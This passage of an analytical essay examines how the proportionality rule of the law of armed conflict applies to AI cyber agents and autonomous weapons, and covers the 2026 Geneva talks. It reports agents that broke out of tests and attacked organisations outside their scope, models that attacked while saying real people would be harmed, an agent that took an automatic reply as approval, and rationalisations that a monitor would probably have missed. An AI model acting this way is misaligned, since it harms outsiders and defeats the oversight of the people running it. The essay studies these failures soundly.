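The staff could save time by assessing the 500 systems instead of the routes, then adding up the harm for whichever systems the agent might use. This works only if the harms are independent. Disabling either a hospital's main server or its backup may hurt nobody while the other works, but disabling both could kill patients. To catch such cases, the staff would have to check all 124,750 pairs of systems. They would also have to guess whether the agent would only read the data on each system or wipe it.

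The military advantage is uncertain too. The user of a Harpy knows it will hit a radar, but not which one. An order to "stop the lorries" leaves even the type of target open. If the agent cannot reach the database, it might disable the fuel depot's accounts, the dispatchers' telephone exchange or the traffic lights on the road to the front. Disabling each would delay the lorries by a different amount, and some may be civilian objects, which the army is not allowed to target. A narrower order to disable only the database would settle the advantage, but the agent would still choose its own route to the database.

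Someone also has to judge whether the harm would be excessive. If Zając's "price tag" works, it is because a commander can list a few types of target and set a limit for each. An agent might come across a payroll server, a clinic's appointment book or a dam's control system, and a commander cannot set a limit for something nobody has listed. The user may not even know whether the proportionality rule will apply, since an operation that begins by copying files could end by cutting off a town's power.

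The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to act only on the systems on a list. Several tests and accidents in 2026 give some idea of how well that works.

### Agents that reached real outsiders

One of these cases was espionage, and the rest were tests, some of which went wrong. None was an attack in armed conflict. To apply the proportionality rule, an attacker must be able to form a reasonable expectation of the harm. The cases are relevant because they show how well the people running the agents foresaw what would happen.

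In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it described as Chinese and state-sponsored had used its Claude Code software to break into companies and government agencies for espionage. People selected the targets, but the software carried out much of the operation and extracted private data "with minimal human supervision", according to Anthropic's account in the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026). The case shows that an agent can carry out much of a real operation, but it is weaker evidence about foreseeability, because the intruders seem to have reached the organisations they meant to reach.

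In July 2026, AI agents reached organisations that nobody had chosen. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing machine-learning models, disclosed a breach by AI agents, and that OpenAI later confirmed the agents had broken out of one of its internal cybersecurity tests. Someone who knew only the agents' task would have had little reason to expect them to break into Hugging Face.

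Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to the systems of three organisations, after a misconfiguration left a test environment connected to the internet. In September, the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a portal for Medicare statistics and accessed non-public files.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident that July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents also took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer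 rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but said several cases had come close to causing harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block hacking. According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. AISI did not specifically tell the agents to leave the rest of the internet alone, because it did not think this was necessary.

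The software developer Simon Willison found the agents' behaviour "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions, but AISI's testers were surprised by how far the agents went. The testers had more experience with such agents than most military staffs are likely to have. The conditions also resemble military use more than public use, because an army that wanted an agent to hack the enemy would have to remove filters that block hacking and let the agent reach networks outside its own.

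AISI also acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and had not reassessed that risk quickly enough as models improved. An army could make the same mistake if it approved an agent once and then replaced the model inside it. In Zając's terms, the approval would need an "expiry date" even if nothing had changed on the battlefield.

### How often agents stray in simulation

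After the July incident, AISI built a test to measure how often agents would behave this way. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which put models into 100 simulated hacking exercises. The instructions named the networks in scope. Internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and in most scenarios the agent started with a summary of earlier attempts that had all failed. Another language model generated the responses to the agent's actions, so nothing reached a real system. AISI ran each scenario five times, with the cyber safeguards off.

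The main outcome was whether the agent tried to deliver malicious code to a software project unrelated to the exercise. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security. GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI tested it on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended before the agent got that far, so longer runs might have produced higher figures.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, extended the test to eight models and obtained slightly different figures for Astra and Sol:

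| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted out-of-scope attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

An army could apparently reduce the problem a great deal by choosing a different model, but the low figures may not be reliable. Anthropic's newer models more often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a behavioural test, and Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say whether these models would stray as rarely without signs of a test.

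The figures for Astra have nearly the opposite problem. In 89% of its runs, Astra wrote in its reasoning that the responses it received were fabricated. An agent that treats its surroundings as fake may attack more freely than it would on a real network, so 29.2% could be too high. Souly and colleagues reply that Astra sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and that the attacks broke its instructions either way.

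OpenAI's own tests put the two models in the reverse order. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. A blog post by the security company Socket, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reports that in one of OpenAI's tests Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI and AISI could both be right, because a model's rate depends on the situations tested. A commander therefore cannot take either figure as the rate for a wartime operation, which would not closely resemble either test.

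### From one run to ten

A small chance of straying becomes a large one if an army launches agents often. If p is the chance that one run includes an out-of-scope attack, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one such attack in ten runs is:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

Sol's p of 0.063 gives about a 48% chance of at least one occurrence in ten launches, and Astra's p of 0.292 gives about a 97% chance. A commander who accepted Sol's 6.3% risk for a single launch would therefore face nearly even odds over ten launches.

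The runs may not be independent. In the ten scenarios where Astra had strayed most often in early testing, Souly and colleagues recorded attacks in 26 of 50 runs (52%), well above its overall rate. Astra evidently strays more in some situations than in others. In an extreme case, it would never stray in half of all situations and would stray 58.4% of the time in the other half, which still averages 29.2%. An army that launched ten agents in ten unrelated situations would still have a 97% chance of at least one out-of-scope attack. If it launched all ten in the same situation, the chance would drop to about 50%, but if that situation was one where Astra strays, the army should expect about six attacks.

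Agents can also influence one another. During AISI's July incident, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts and material it left behind. If one agent's mistake makes the next agent's mistake more likely, multiplying their individual chances of error will underestimate the risk of many making mistakes at once.

### Limits written as instructions

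Clearer instructions help a good deal. In the ten worst scenarios, Souly and colleagues added one sentence telling Astra that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, and the attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. At that rate, about 8%, the chance of at least one attack in ten independent runs would still be 57%.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested how much evidence it would take to stop Mythos 5. They took the summary of its progress from just before the most serious action in July and added statements that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they let the agent continue in a simulation. With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm real people. Even with 16, it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still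 attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They point out that such an order would normally come in the user's instructions rather than a progress summary, which may have weakened its effect.

Stuxnet's limit was more dependable than an instruction to a language model because it was a condition in the code. A model processes an instruction to avoid civilian systems together with the rest of its input, including the goal it has so far failed to reach. An army could add a fixed check outside the model that blocks any action against a system not on a list of permitted targets. This would protect civilians only if the list were right and the check correctly identified which system each action would affect.

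Another option is a second program that reads the agent's reasoning and raises an alarm. But Järviniemi and colleagues report that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming, on poor grounds, that the targets were simulated, and that a monitor may accept this explanation. Anthropic concluded that its own monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a similar incident for this reason.

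### What a commander could foresee

Jensen's careful commander, who maps and monitors a network, does not break the law if malware escapes through a link that nobody knew about. A commander who launches an AI agent today would find that defence harder to use. AISI has published evidence that some models attack outsiders, so a reasonable commander would have to expect some chance of such an attack.

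An estimate of civilian harm depends on the chance of an out-of-scope attack and also on H, the average harm when the agent does stray. With Astra's rate, the expected harm from straying is 0.292 × H. In AISI's July incident the harm seems to have been about zero, partly because a maintainer refused the code. If he had accepted it, the code could have reached everybody who installed the project's software, and the harm might have spread as widely as NotPetya's. The commander cannot work out H in advance without knowing which outsiders the agent would pick.

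Even people who know a network well may not know how an agent will get through it. In December 2026 AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. It had built the network with a security firm, without deliberately including a route for an attacker, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped review the security design. AISI gave the agents an objective but no route to it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra reached the objective in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. The network contained a configuration mistake that gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

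The test does not show that agents would do as well in war, because the safeguards were off, no human defenders were responding, and the network was small and had no real users. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that an NCSC official warned against reading it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The test matters for proportionality because the route was new to the people who had designed the network, and an army knows much less about an enemy's network than AISI knew about its own.

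The Lieber Institute report describes a workshop whose participants thought that commanders could ask the engineers who maintain a system about its reliability, but that the available tests often cannot establish it. They expected that, until better safeguards and monitoring exist, commanders would struggle to judge whether using such systems is reasonable.

One way around this is to use agents only where they cannot reach civilian systems, as Zając would send autonomous weapons to places without civilians. The closest equivalent to such a place is a military network with no outside connections. Few networks are that isolated, and Stuxnet got both into and out of one that was supposed to be.

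### A difference of kind or of degree

Participants in the same workshop, held online in November 2025 by members of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point and the Netherlands Defence Academy, discussed whether AI creates a new kind of legal problem. Some thought it makes only a difference of degree. They argued that AI may make cyber operations faster, larger and harder to detect, but that the possible effects are the same as before, so existing law is generally sufficient. Others replied that the technology is changing too fast for anyone to be confident about this, and that the number of operations may outgrow states' ability to protect their networks. They wanted lawyers to be ready to revisit their conclusions. The published report mostly agrees with the first group and finds no qualitative difference that would challenge existing law.

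Two of the organisers, Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers, had already tried to isolate what AI adds. In *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (Lieber Institute, 2025), they attribute many of the supposed problems to other causes. The word "excessive" is vague whatever the weapon. Dual-use servers and hidden users make targets hard to identify in any cyber operation. Opaque software that may behave differently after its legal review is also a problem for drones. Pouw and Pijpers suspect that combining AI with cyber operations still creates something new, but they leave the details to later work.

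A comparison with human hackers supports the view that the difference is one of degree. A commander who sends a team of hackers into an enemy network doesn't know their exact route either, but approves a goal and some limits and relies on the team to make sensible choices. The AISI tests included no human teams, so they cannot show how often people would stray under the same pressure.

However, unlike an agent, the members of the team have their own duties under the law and can face prosecution. They can also ask for orders when they find a hospital's server in the way, but asking protects civilians only if somebody with authority reads the question. In the ten worst scenarios, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs. It always received the same automatic reply, telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked.

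The workshop's two camps may disagree less than it seems. The first group is right that the proportionality rule is the same for an agent as for a bomb. But the rule requires the attacker to form an expectation of the harm, and a commander who can't form one has no basis for concluding that the attack is proportionate. A change of degree in the technology could therefore make agents so unpredictable that nobody could justify a launch that was justifiable before.

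### Agents as estimators of harm

Agents make civilian harm difficult to estimate, but they could also help with the estimate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told analysts to find out how systems are linked and which ones share similar code, which may take more time than a staff has. An agent could map the links between a supply service's network and the hospitals, banks and telephone companies around it. It could then list what would fail if the army disabled a given server, and suggest another server whose loss would affect fewer civilians. A person would still judge whether the harm was excessive, so the agent would serve as a decision-support system.

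Pouw and Pijpers list such uses, including software that combines data on how civilian and military systems depend on each other and models the effects of an attack. In the Lieber Institute's *New Technologies, Armed Conflict, and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), Maria Tolppa, a researcher at CCDCOE, also expects AI to help decision-makers understand an attack's likely consequences, provided that it informs human judgement rather than replacing it. Neither article gives data on how accurate the predictions are. Tolppa warns that technology can make a wrong conclusion look precise when the data are incomplete.

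There is much better evidence that agents can find routes. In the Zero Energy test, they found ways through a network that its builders had not planned, and an estimator needs the same ability to discover that a military server also supports a clinic. But AISI scored the agents on whether they gained control of certain systems and did not ask them to predict what else would stop working. An agent could therefore score well and still fail to identify an ambulance service that depends on a server it reached.

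A more relevant test would use a copy of a network with simulated civilian services. The agent would predict which services would fail if the army disabled each server, and the testers would then disable the servers one at a time and compare the results with the predictions. They would also have to disable servers in combination, because of cases like the hospital's backup. A good result would apply only to networks that resembled the copy. It would still be more feedback than bomb analysts usually get, if Garlasco is right that the Pentagon rarely compares estimates with results.

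Järviniemi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about whether agents would recognise harm. In one experiment, once the summary contained enough information, all seven models consistently answered that the attack would harm real people, but six of them often attacked anyway when they resumed the task. The models could evidently use the information, at least when asked. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned real-world harm in 11% to 57% of the runs in which the model attacked.

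This suggests that an army should not take its estimate of harm from an agent already trying to complete the mission. It could instead ask a separate model that has no goal to achieve. Järviniemi and colleagues did not test this arrangement, but they found that, as the task went on, Mythos 5 claimed more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this.

The researchers also identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about the maintainer, and every one favoured the conclusion that he was simulated. Random errors tend to cancel out if staff ask a model several times. If one estimate of the deaths from an attack is 16 and another is 32, the average is 24, which may be about right. But if the true figure is 24 and every estimate is too low by half, staff who ask a hundred times will get 12 each time, and may be more confident in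 it because the answers agree.

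## Whether a human must approve each attack

If a machine's estimates of civilian harm can be wrong in the same direction every time, an obvious safeguard is to have a person approve each attack. For more than a decade, governments have discussed how much human involvement autonomous weapons need. Their latest conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to spend two more years on the subject, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

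People who want human judgement in the decision usually give one of three reasons: the law binds only people, today's machines cannot weigh context well enough, or someone must answer for the result. A machine that could weigh context well enough would remove only the second reason. None of the three shows that a person must approve every strike.

### The law binds people

The ICRC argues that the law binds people, not weapons, so a person has to determine whether an attack is lawful. On this view, a person would still have that duty even if software matched the best military lawyers on every test.

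The usual reply is that existing law requires attacks to be lawful but does not give humans any particular role in them. On this view, a commander can rely on a weapon that avoids excessive harm, much as they rely on a fuze. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, reports that the United States opposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in a draft that states were discussing, because it said the law of war contains no such requirement. Russia and Israel also opposed the phrase. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that human control matters but that each state should choose its forms and methods, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

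But the proportionality rule depends on what the attacker expected, so a lawful outcome cannot be the whole test. Under present law, a person must hold that expectation, and it must be reasonable.

But a person can base an expectation on evidence about the weapon. Suppose a drone in realistic tests aborted 999 of every 1,000 strikes that a panel of officers had called clearly excessive. A commander could then reasonably expect it to avoid nearly all such strikes, without knowing what it would find. The two sides would disagree about whether the commander had judged the attack or only the weapon. Bruun and colleagues found that states had not agreed on how far people may rely on autonomous functions in this way.

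The ICRC's argument therefore supports what the ICRC asks for, a human judgement by the time someone activates the weapon. It doesn't show that a person must approve each strike. For example, a commander who sends a drone to hunt tanks in an empty desert can judge all its possible strikes at once.

### Today's machines cannot weigh context

The claim that machines are not good enough is about the present, so evidence could overturn it, but a fair amount of evidence now supports it. In Drinkall's study, language models chose different numbers of dual-use targets when only the region changed. In AISI's tests, most of the models attacked outsiders even though they said, when asked, that the attack would harm real people.

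To overturn the claim, a system would have to refuse clearly excessive strikes, accept fewer civilian deaths when the military advantage fell, and ignore irrelevant details. It would have to do this even in places unlike those where it was tested and against an enemy trying to fool it. It would not need to find the right answer in close cases, because officers do not agree on one. In a fair comparison, human officers would have the same information and time as the system.

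Some earlier claims of this kind already look wrong, such as Wagner's doubts in 2012 that software could make sense of the two boys chasing a ball. So anyone who supports requiring human approval only because machines are incompetent should be ready to drop the requirement if machines improve. A treaty based on that reason should include a review date.

A human approver helps only by adding something the machine lacks. The general who approved the 2017 Mosul strike knew too little for his approval to protect anyone. If an officer sees only a target's label and the software's estimate of two deaths, the officer's approval mostly repeats the software's judgement, even without automation bias. An officer who has just heard that the enemy has postponed its offensive can add a great deal.

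### Someone must answer for the result

The accountability argument is that if no human approves each attack, there may be nobody to hold responsible when a strike goes wrong. If an autonomous drone hits a radar beside a market and kills 40 people, the programmer did not know about the market, the commander did not choose the radar, and nobody can punish the drone. ThePrint reports that Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Geneva expert talks, said some participants wanted new rules to close supposed accountability gaps of this kind.

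The state would still be responsible for the strike, as it is for whatever its armed forces do with any weapon. Convicting an individual is harder, because the war crime requires knowledge that the harm will be clearly excessive. A commander who launched the radar-hunting drone, with its 5% chance of ending at the market, could truthfully say that he expected it to harm nobody. He could say the same about each launch even if he made twenty. A prosecutor would find it much easier to prove knowledge if an officer had looked at the market on a screen and approved the strike.

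Critics of the argument can point out that this gap is not new. An artillery officer with bad intelligence may also kill 40 people without committing a war crime, and the law does not make someone criminally liable for every wrongful death. But an army could make such cases more common by choosing weapons that let its officers attack without knowing what they will hit.

A better reply is that states can assign responsibility without requiring a human to approve each strike. They could hold the person who activates a weapon responsible for failures they should have foreseen, and punish reckless launches as well as knowing ones. Arkin's governor already applies part of this idea by requiring a human to accept responsibility before the robot may use lethal force.

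Requiring approval can put the blame on the wrong person. An officer who has 20 seconds to check a machine's proposal may be unable to catch its mistake. If the strike kills a family, his approval is on record, while the people who set that time limit or accepted the software's error rate may never be investigated. Accountability therefore requires a decision that someone had the time and information to make, and records good enough for an investigator to reconstruct what the machine did.

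### Three ways to involve a human

The choice is wider than full autonomy or a person approving every strike. The main arrangements make different demands:

| Arrangement | What the person must know | When the person decides | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each strike | The target, the civilians near it and its military value now | Before every strike | There is no strike |
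| Approval of a bounded mission | What the weapon could hit within its limits, and how that could change | Once, before launch | The weapon may strike within its limits after launch |
| Supervision with a stop control | The same as for approving each strike, but in time to intervene | Throughout the mission | The weapon strikes |

The last column matters most when the person is overloaded. As an invented example, suppose one officer oversees 40 drones, each drone finds a target every 20 minutes, and the officer needs 45 seconds to assess a target. In 20 minutes the drones find 40 targets, but the officer can assess only about 27. If the drones need approval for each attack, they don't attack the other 13. If the officer can only stop attacks, the drones attack those 13 without anyone having assessed them.

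A stop control also fails if the strike lands before a person can stop it. If a drone hits its target 20 seconds after selecting it, an officer who needs 45 seconds to step in will always be too late. If jamming cuts the radio link, a drone that needs approval cannot attack, but one that a person only supervises still can, unless its designers made it abort whenever the link fails.

Approving a bounded mission takes foresight rather than constant attention. The person must set the area, duration and permitted targets so that no reasonably foreseeable strike would be excessive. This works well for hunting radars over open country but badly in a city, where too much can change after launch. It also depends on the machine staying within its limits. Stuxnet's code kept it within its limits more reliably than written instructions did for Mythos 5.

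An army can combine these arrangements. A commander could approve a mission over open country, let an operator stop it, and require fresh approval for any strike near a building. This probably protects civilians better than nominal approval of every strike, because the operator can concentrate on the strikes where a person is most likely to notice something that changes the judgement.

### American policy

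The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Under its 2023 text, designers must make sure that the people who command and operate a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a human to approve each attack. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and a commander may exercise judgement by deciding where, when and against which type of target to launch, so a weapon like the Harpy could meet this standard.

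The directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them. It exempts some systems, such as human-supervised ones that defend a ship or a base from incoming missiles, when people may have too little time to approve each shot. The review can stop a badly designed weapon, but officials cannot know at that stage whether a market near a future target will be open during the attack.

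The 2023 directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it doesn't require the designers of an American AI cyber agent to leave room for human judgement. The law of war still applies to the agent if it is used in an armed conflict.

### What the Red Cross wants in a treaty

The ICRC wants binding rules that go further than current law. In August 2026 it proposed two additions to a draft that the expert group in Geneva was considering. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. It would also allow other autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

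The ICRC wants the ban because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of breaking the law. They might attack civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC also fears that police forces, armed groups or criminals would acquire the weapons.

The restriction to military objects addresses the problem of targets whose status can change, because an object such as a tank rarely does. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to ordinary use. An autonomous weapon with an outdated description of the bus might destroy it when the passengers were civilians again.

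This restriction would also make the military advantage easier to judge in advance, since destroying a working radar or tank nearly always brings some advantage. But it doesn't solve the problem of the radar beside the market. To address that, the ICRC relies on limits on where and how long the weapon operates, and on a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

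None of these proposals requires a person to approve each strike. Under them, an army could still send autonomous weapons against radars in an area without civilians.

### What the expert group agreed

The expert group met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. It met formally for 30 days over three years to draft elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group adopted the elements by consensus at a session that ended early on 5 September 2026.

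According to the chair's summary, the agreed text requires human control and judgement to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. Italy's delegate said people may exercise this control "directly or indirectly". In a statement that appears in another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it joined the consensus on the understanding that the wording creates no new legal standard, does not require constant direct control, and still allows autonomous functions within limits that a human authorised earlier.

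Türkiye's reading is a national position and does not bind the other states. But the text would be hard to read as requiring a human to approve every strike, because it covers weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. To require that approval, states would have had to ban all such weapons, and the group chose instead to prohibit some and regulate the rest.

The final text is weaker than the draft the ICRC supported in August. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia, the United States and some other states for insisting on changes. The final version does not mention design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

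Those four omissions directly affect the arguments for human judgement, because a commander who has to judge an attack when the weapon is activated needs to predict what it will do, and an investigator needs to trace what it did. The chair said that the text still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That requirement preserves some of what was omitted, but it is less specific about what a designer would have to build or record.

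Delegates disagreed about how much they had achieved. The United States praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement as a critical advance. Austria said the outcome was well below its expectations, and Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying human judgement. France listed gaps for later work, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. A person's approval of a search area offers little protection if the weapon can extend that area itself.

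### The Geneva review conference

The elements were not a treaty, so the next decision was up to the CCW's review conference, which opened on 16 November 2026. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. In October, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly had backed a call to negotiate.

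The conference decides by consensus, so a majority was not enough. Russia had said in September that existing law applies fully to weapons that use AI, that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. The United States wanted the group to spend several more years clarifying how existing law applies, with states voluntarily sharing what they do to comply. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS as reporting that in November both countries opposed a binding agreement.

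Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate". The conference settled on a mandate to "elaborate" or "develop" an instrument (reports differ on the word). Anews reports that the expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend its legal form in 2028. The instrument could be a binding protocol or a document without legal force.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The agreement commits states to producing an instrument, whereas the expert group's earlier task was only to draft elements of one. But states that opposed binding rules in 2026 can do so again in 2028, and any one of them can block a protocol.

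Campaigners have suggested moving the negotiations to the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. A treaty made there could be stricter, but it would bind only the states that joined it. Russia has said that discussing the subject in other forums is counterproductive. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, has also warned against leaving the CCW.

### Whether these texts cover cyber agents

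The Geneva elements probably don't cover an AI cyber agent, but the chair said their definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its main function or its designers' purpose. Someone could therefore argue that an agent able to cut a hospital's power meets the definition because it can select and engage a target.

The setting suggests a narrower reading. The convention covers conventional weapons, and the group's mandate covers "lethal" systems. According to SIPRI, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping that word when most states wanted to drop it. The UN's disarmament research institute presented delegates with a field manual that offered scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, according to an event listing by UNODA (2026). The listing does not mention cyber operations.

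The ICRC's proposals would also suit cyber agents poorly. Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature works for tanks and warships, but in a network the most useful target may be a commercial server that has become a military objective only because an army uses it. The limit would rule out many dual-use servers and telephone exchanges. That would protect civilians, but it would also forbid many of the operations for which an army might want an agent.

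Nobody wrote the American directive or the Geneva elements with AI cyber agents in mind, and on their likely reading, neither settles how much human judgement such an agent needs. The general law of war still applies, so an army that follows the ICRC's reasoning would have to judge an agent's possible attacks before launching it.

### Defence that strikes back

Automated cyber defence is the hardest case for a rule that humans must approve attacks. Suppose malware has infected 10 computers in an army's supply network when the defenders notice it, and the number doubles every minute. A machine could respond within a second, but if an officer needs five minutes to approve the response, the malware will have infected 320 computers by then.

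Margulies argues from this need for speed that states must be able to use autonomous cyber agents without prior human approval. He accepts that the agents can be biased, hard to understand and poor at judging context. But he thinks a broad ban would favour whoever attacks first, because victims that obeyed the law would respond too slowly. He would instead require the defending state to take four precautions:

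- **Reconnaissance:** map the adversary's network before any attack, so that the agent knows more about what it might damage.
- **Coordination:** use several systems together, with at least one watching the agent that responds.
- **Repair:** help other countries fix networks that the response has harmed.
- **Review:** check the agent's performance regularly and change it where necessary.

If a state took these precautions and its agent still caused harm that would otherwise be disproportionate, Margulies would allow the state a reasonable margin for error.

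The precautions address real weaknesses, but some work better than others. Reconnaissance helps if the attack comes from a server the defender has already mapped, but much less if it comes through a hijacked hospital computer that nobody has examined. Coordination depends on a second system that can recognise a bad decision, and Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed behaviour like that of Mythos 5. Repair and review mostly happen after the damage is done.

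The margin for error is harder to accept. Urgency already counts in the proportionality comparison, because stopping an attack in progress may be a large military advantage. If the law also allowed more civilian harm because the defender was in a hurry, it would count urgency twice, and the patients of the hijacked hospital would suffer the additional harm.

A more basic objection is that the need for speed does not justify entering someone else's network. Within seconds, the defenders' machine could disconnect the 10 infected computers, block the malware's traffic and restore lost files from backups, all inside the army's own network. It could do this without an officer's approval or special permission under international law. Mistakes could still hurt people, for example if the machine cut off access to a military hospital's records. But the army controls the systems on its own network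 and can find out beforehand which ones the machine must not disconnect.

Striking back may not stop a cyberattack. Disabling the computer that had sent NotPetya, for example, would have left the other copies running. If TNT's main network had automatically attacked the source of its infection, it would have hit the company's own branch in Ukraine.

Defenders sometimes cannot stop an attack just by defending their own network. An outside server might be directing the attack step by step, or sending so much traffic that it blocks the defender's connection before any filter can act. The defender can often ask an internet provider to cut off the traffic, but in wartime the provider may be unable or unwilling to help. Disabling the server might then be the only quick way to stop the attack.

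In an armed conflict, the proportionality rule would still apply if disabling the server counts as an attack, because the rule has no exemption for defence. Outside an armed conflict, the state would have to satisfy the separate rules on self-defence or countermeasures.

Approving a bounded mission in advance can meet much of the need for speed. Before any attack, officers and engineers could examine servers that the enemy is known to use, estimate what else depends on each one, and approve a short list that the agent may disable immediately under stated conditions. Each approval would need an expiry date, because a server that carries only military traffic now may serve a clinic a month later. If an attack comes from a server that is not on the list, the agent would defend the army's own network at once and refer any strike to a person. The referral would sometimes delay a strike by a few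 minutes, which an officer could use to find out whether the server belongs to a hospital.
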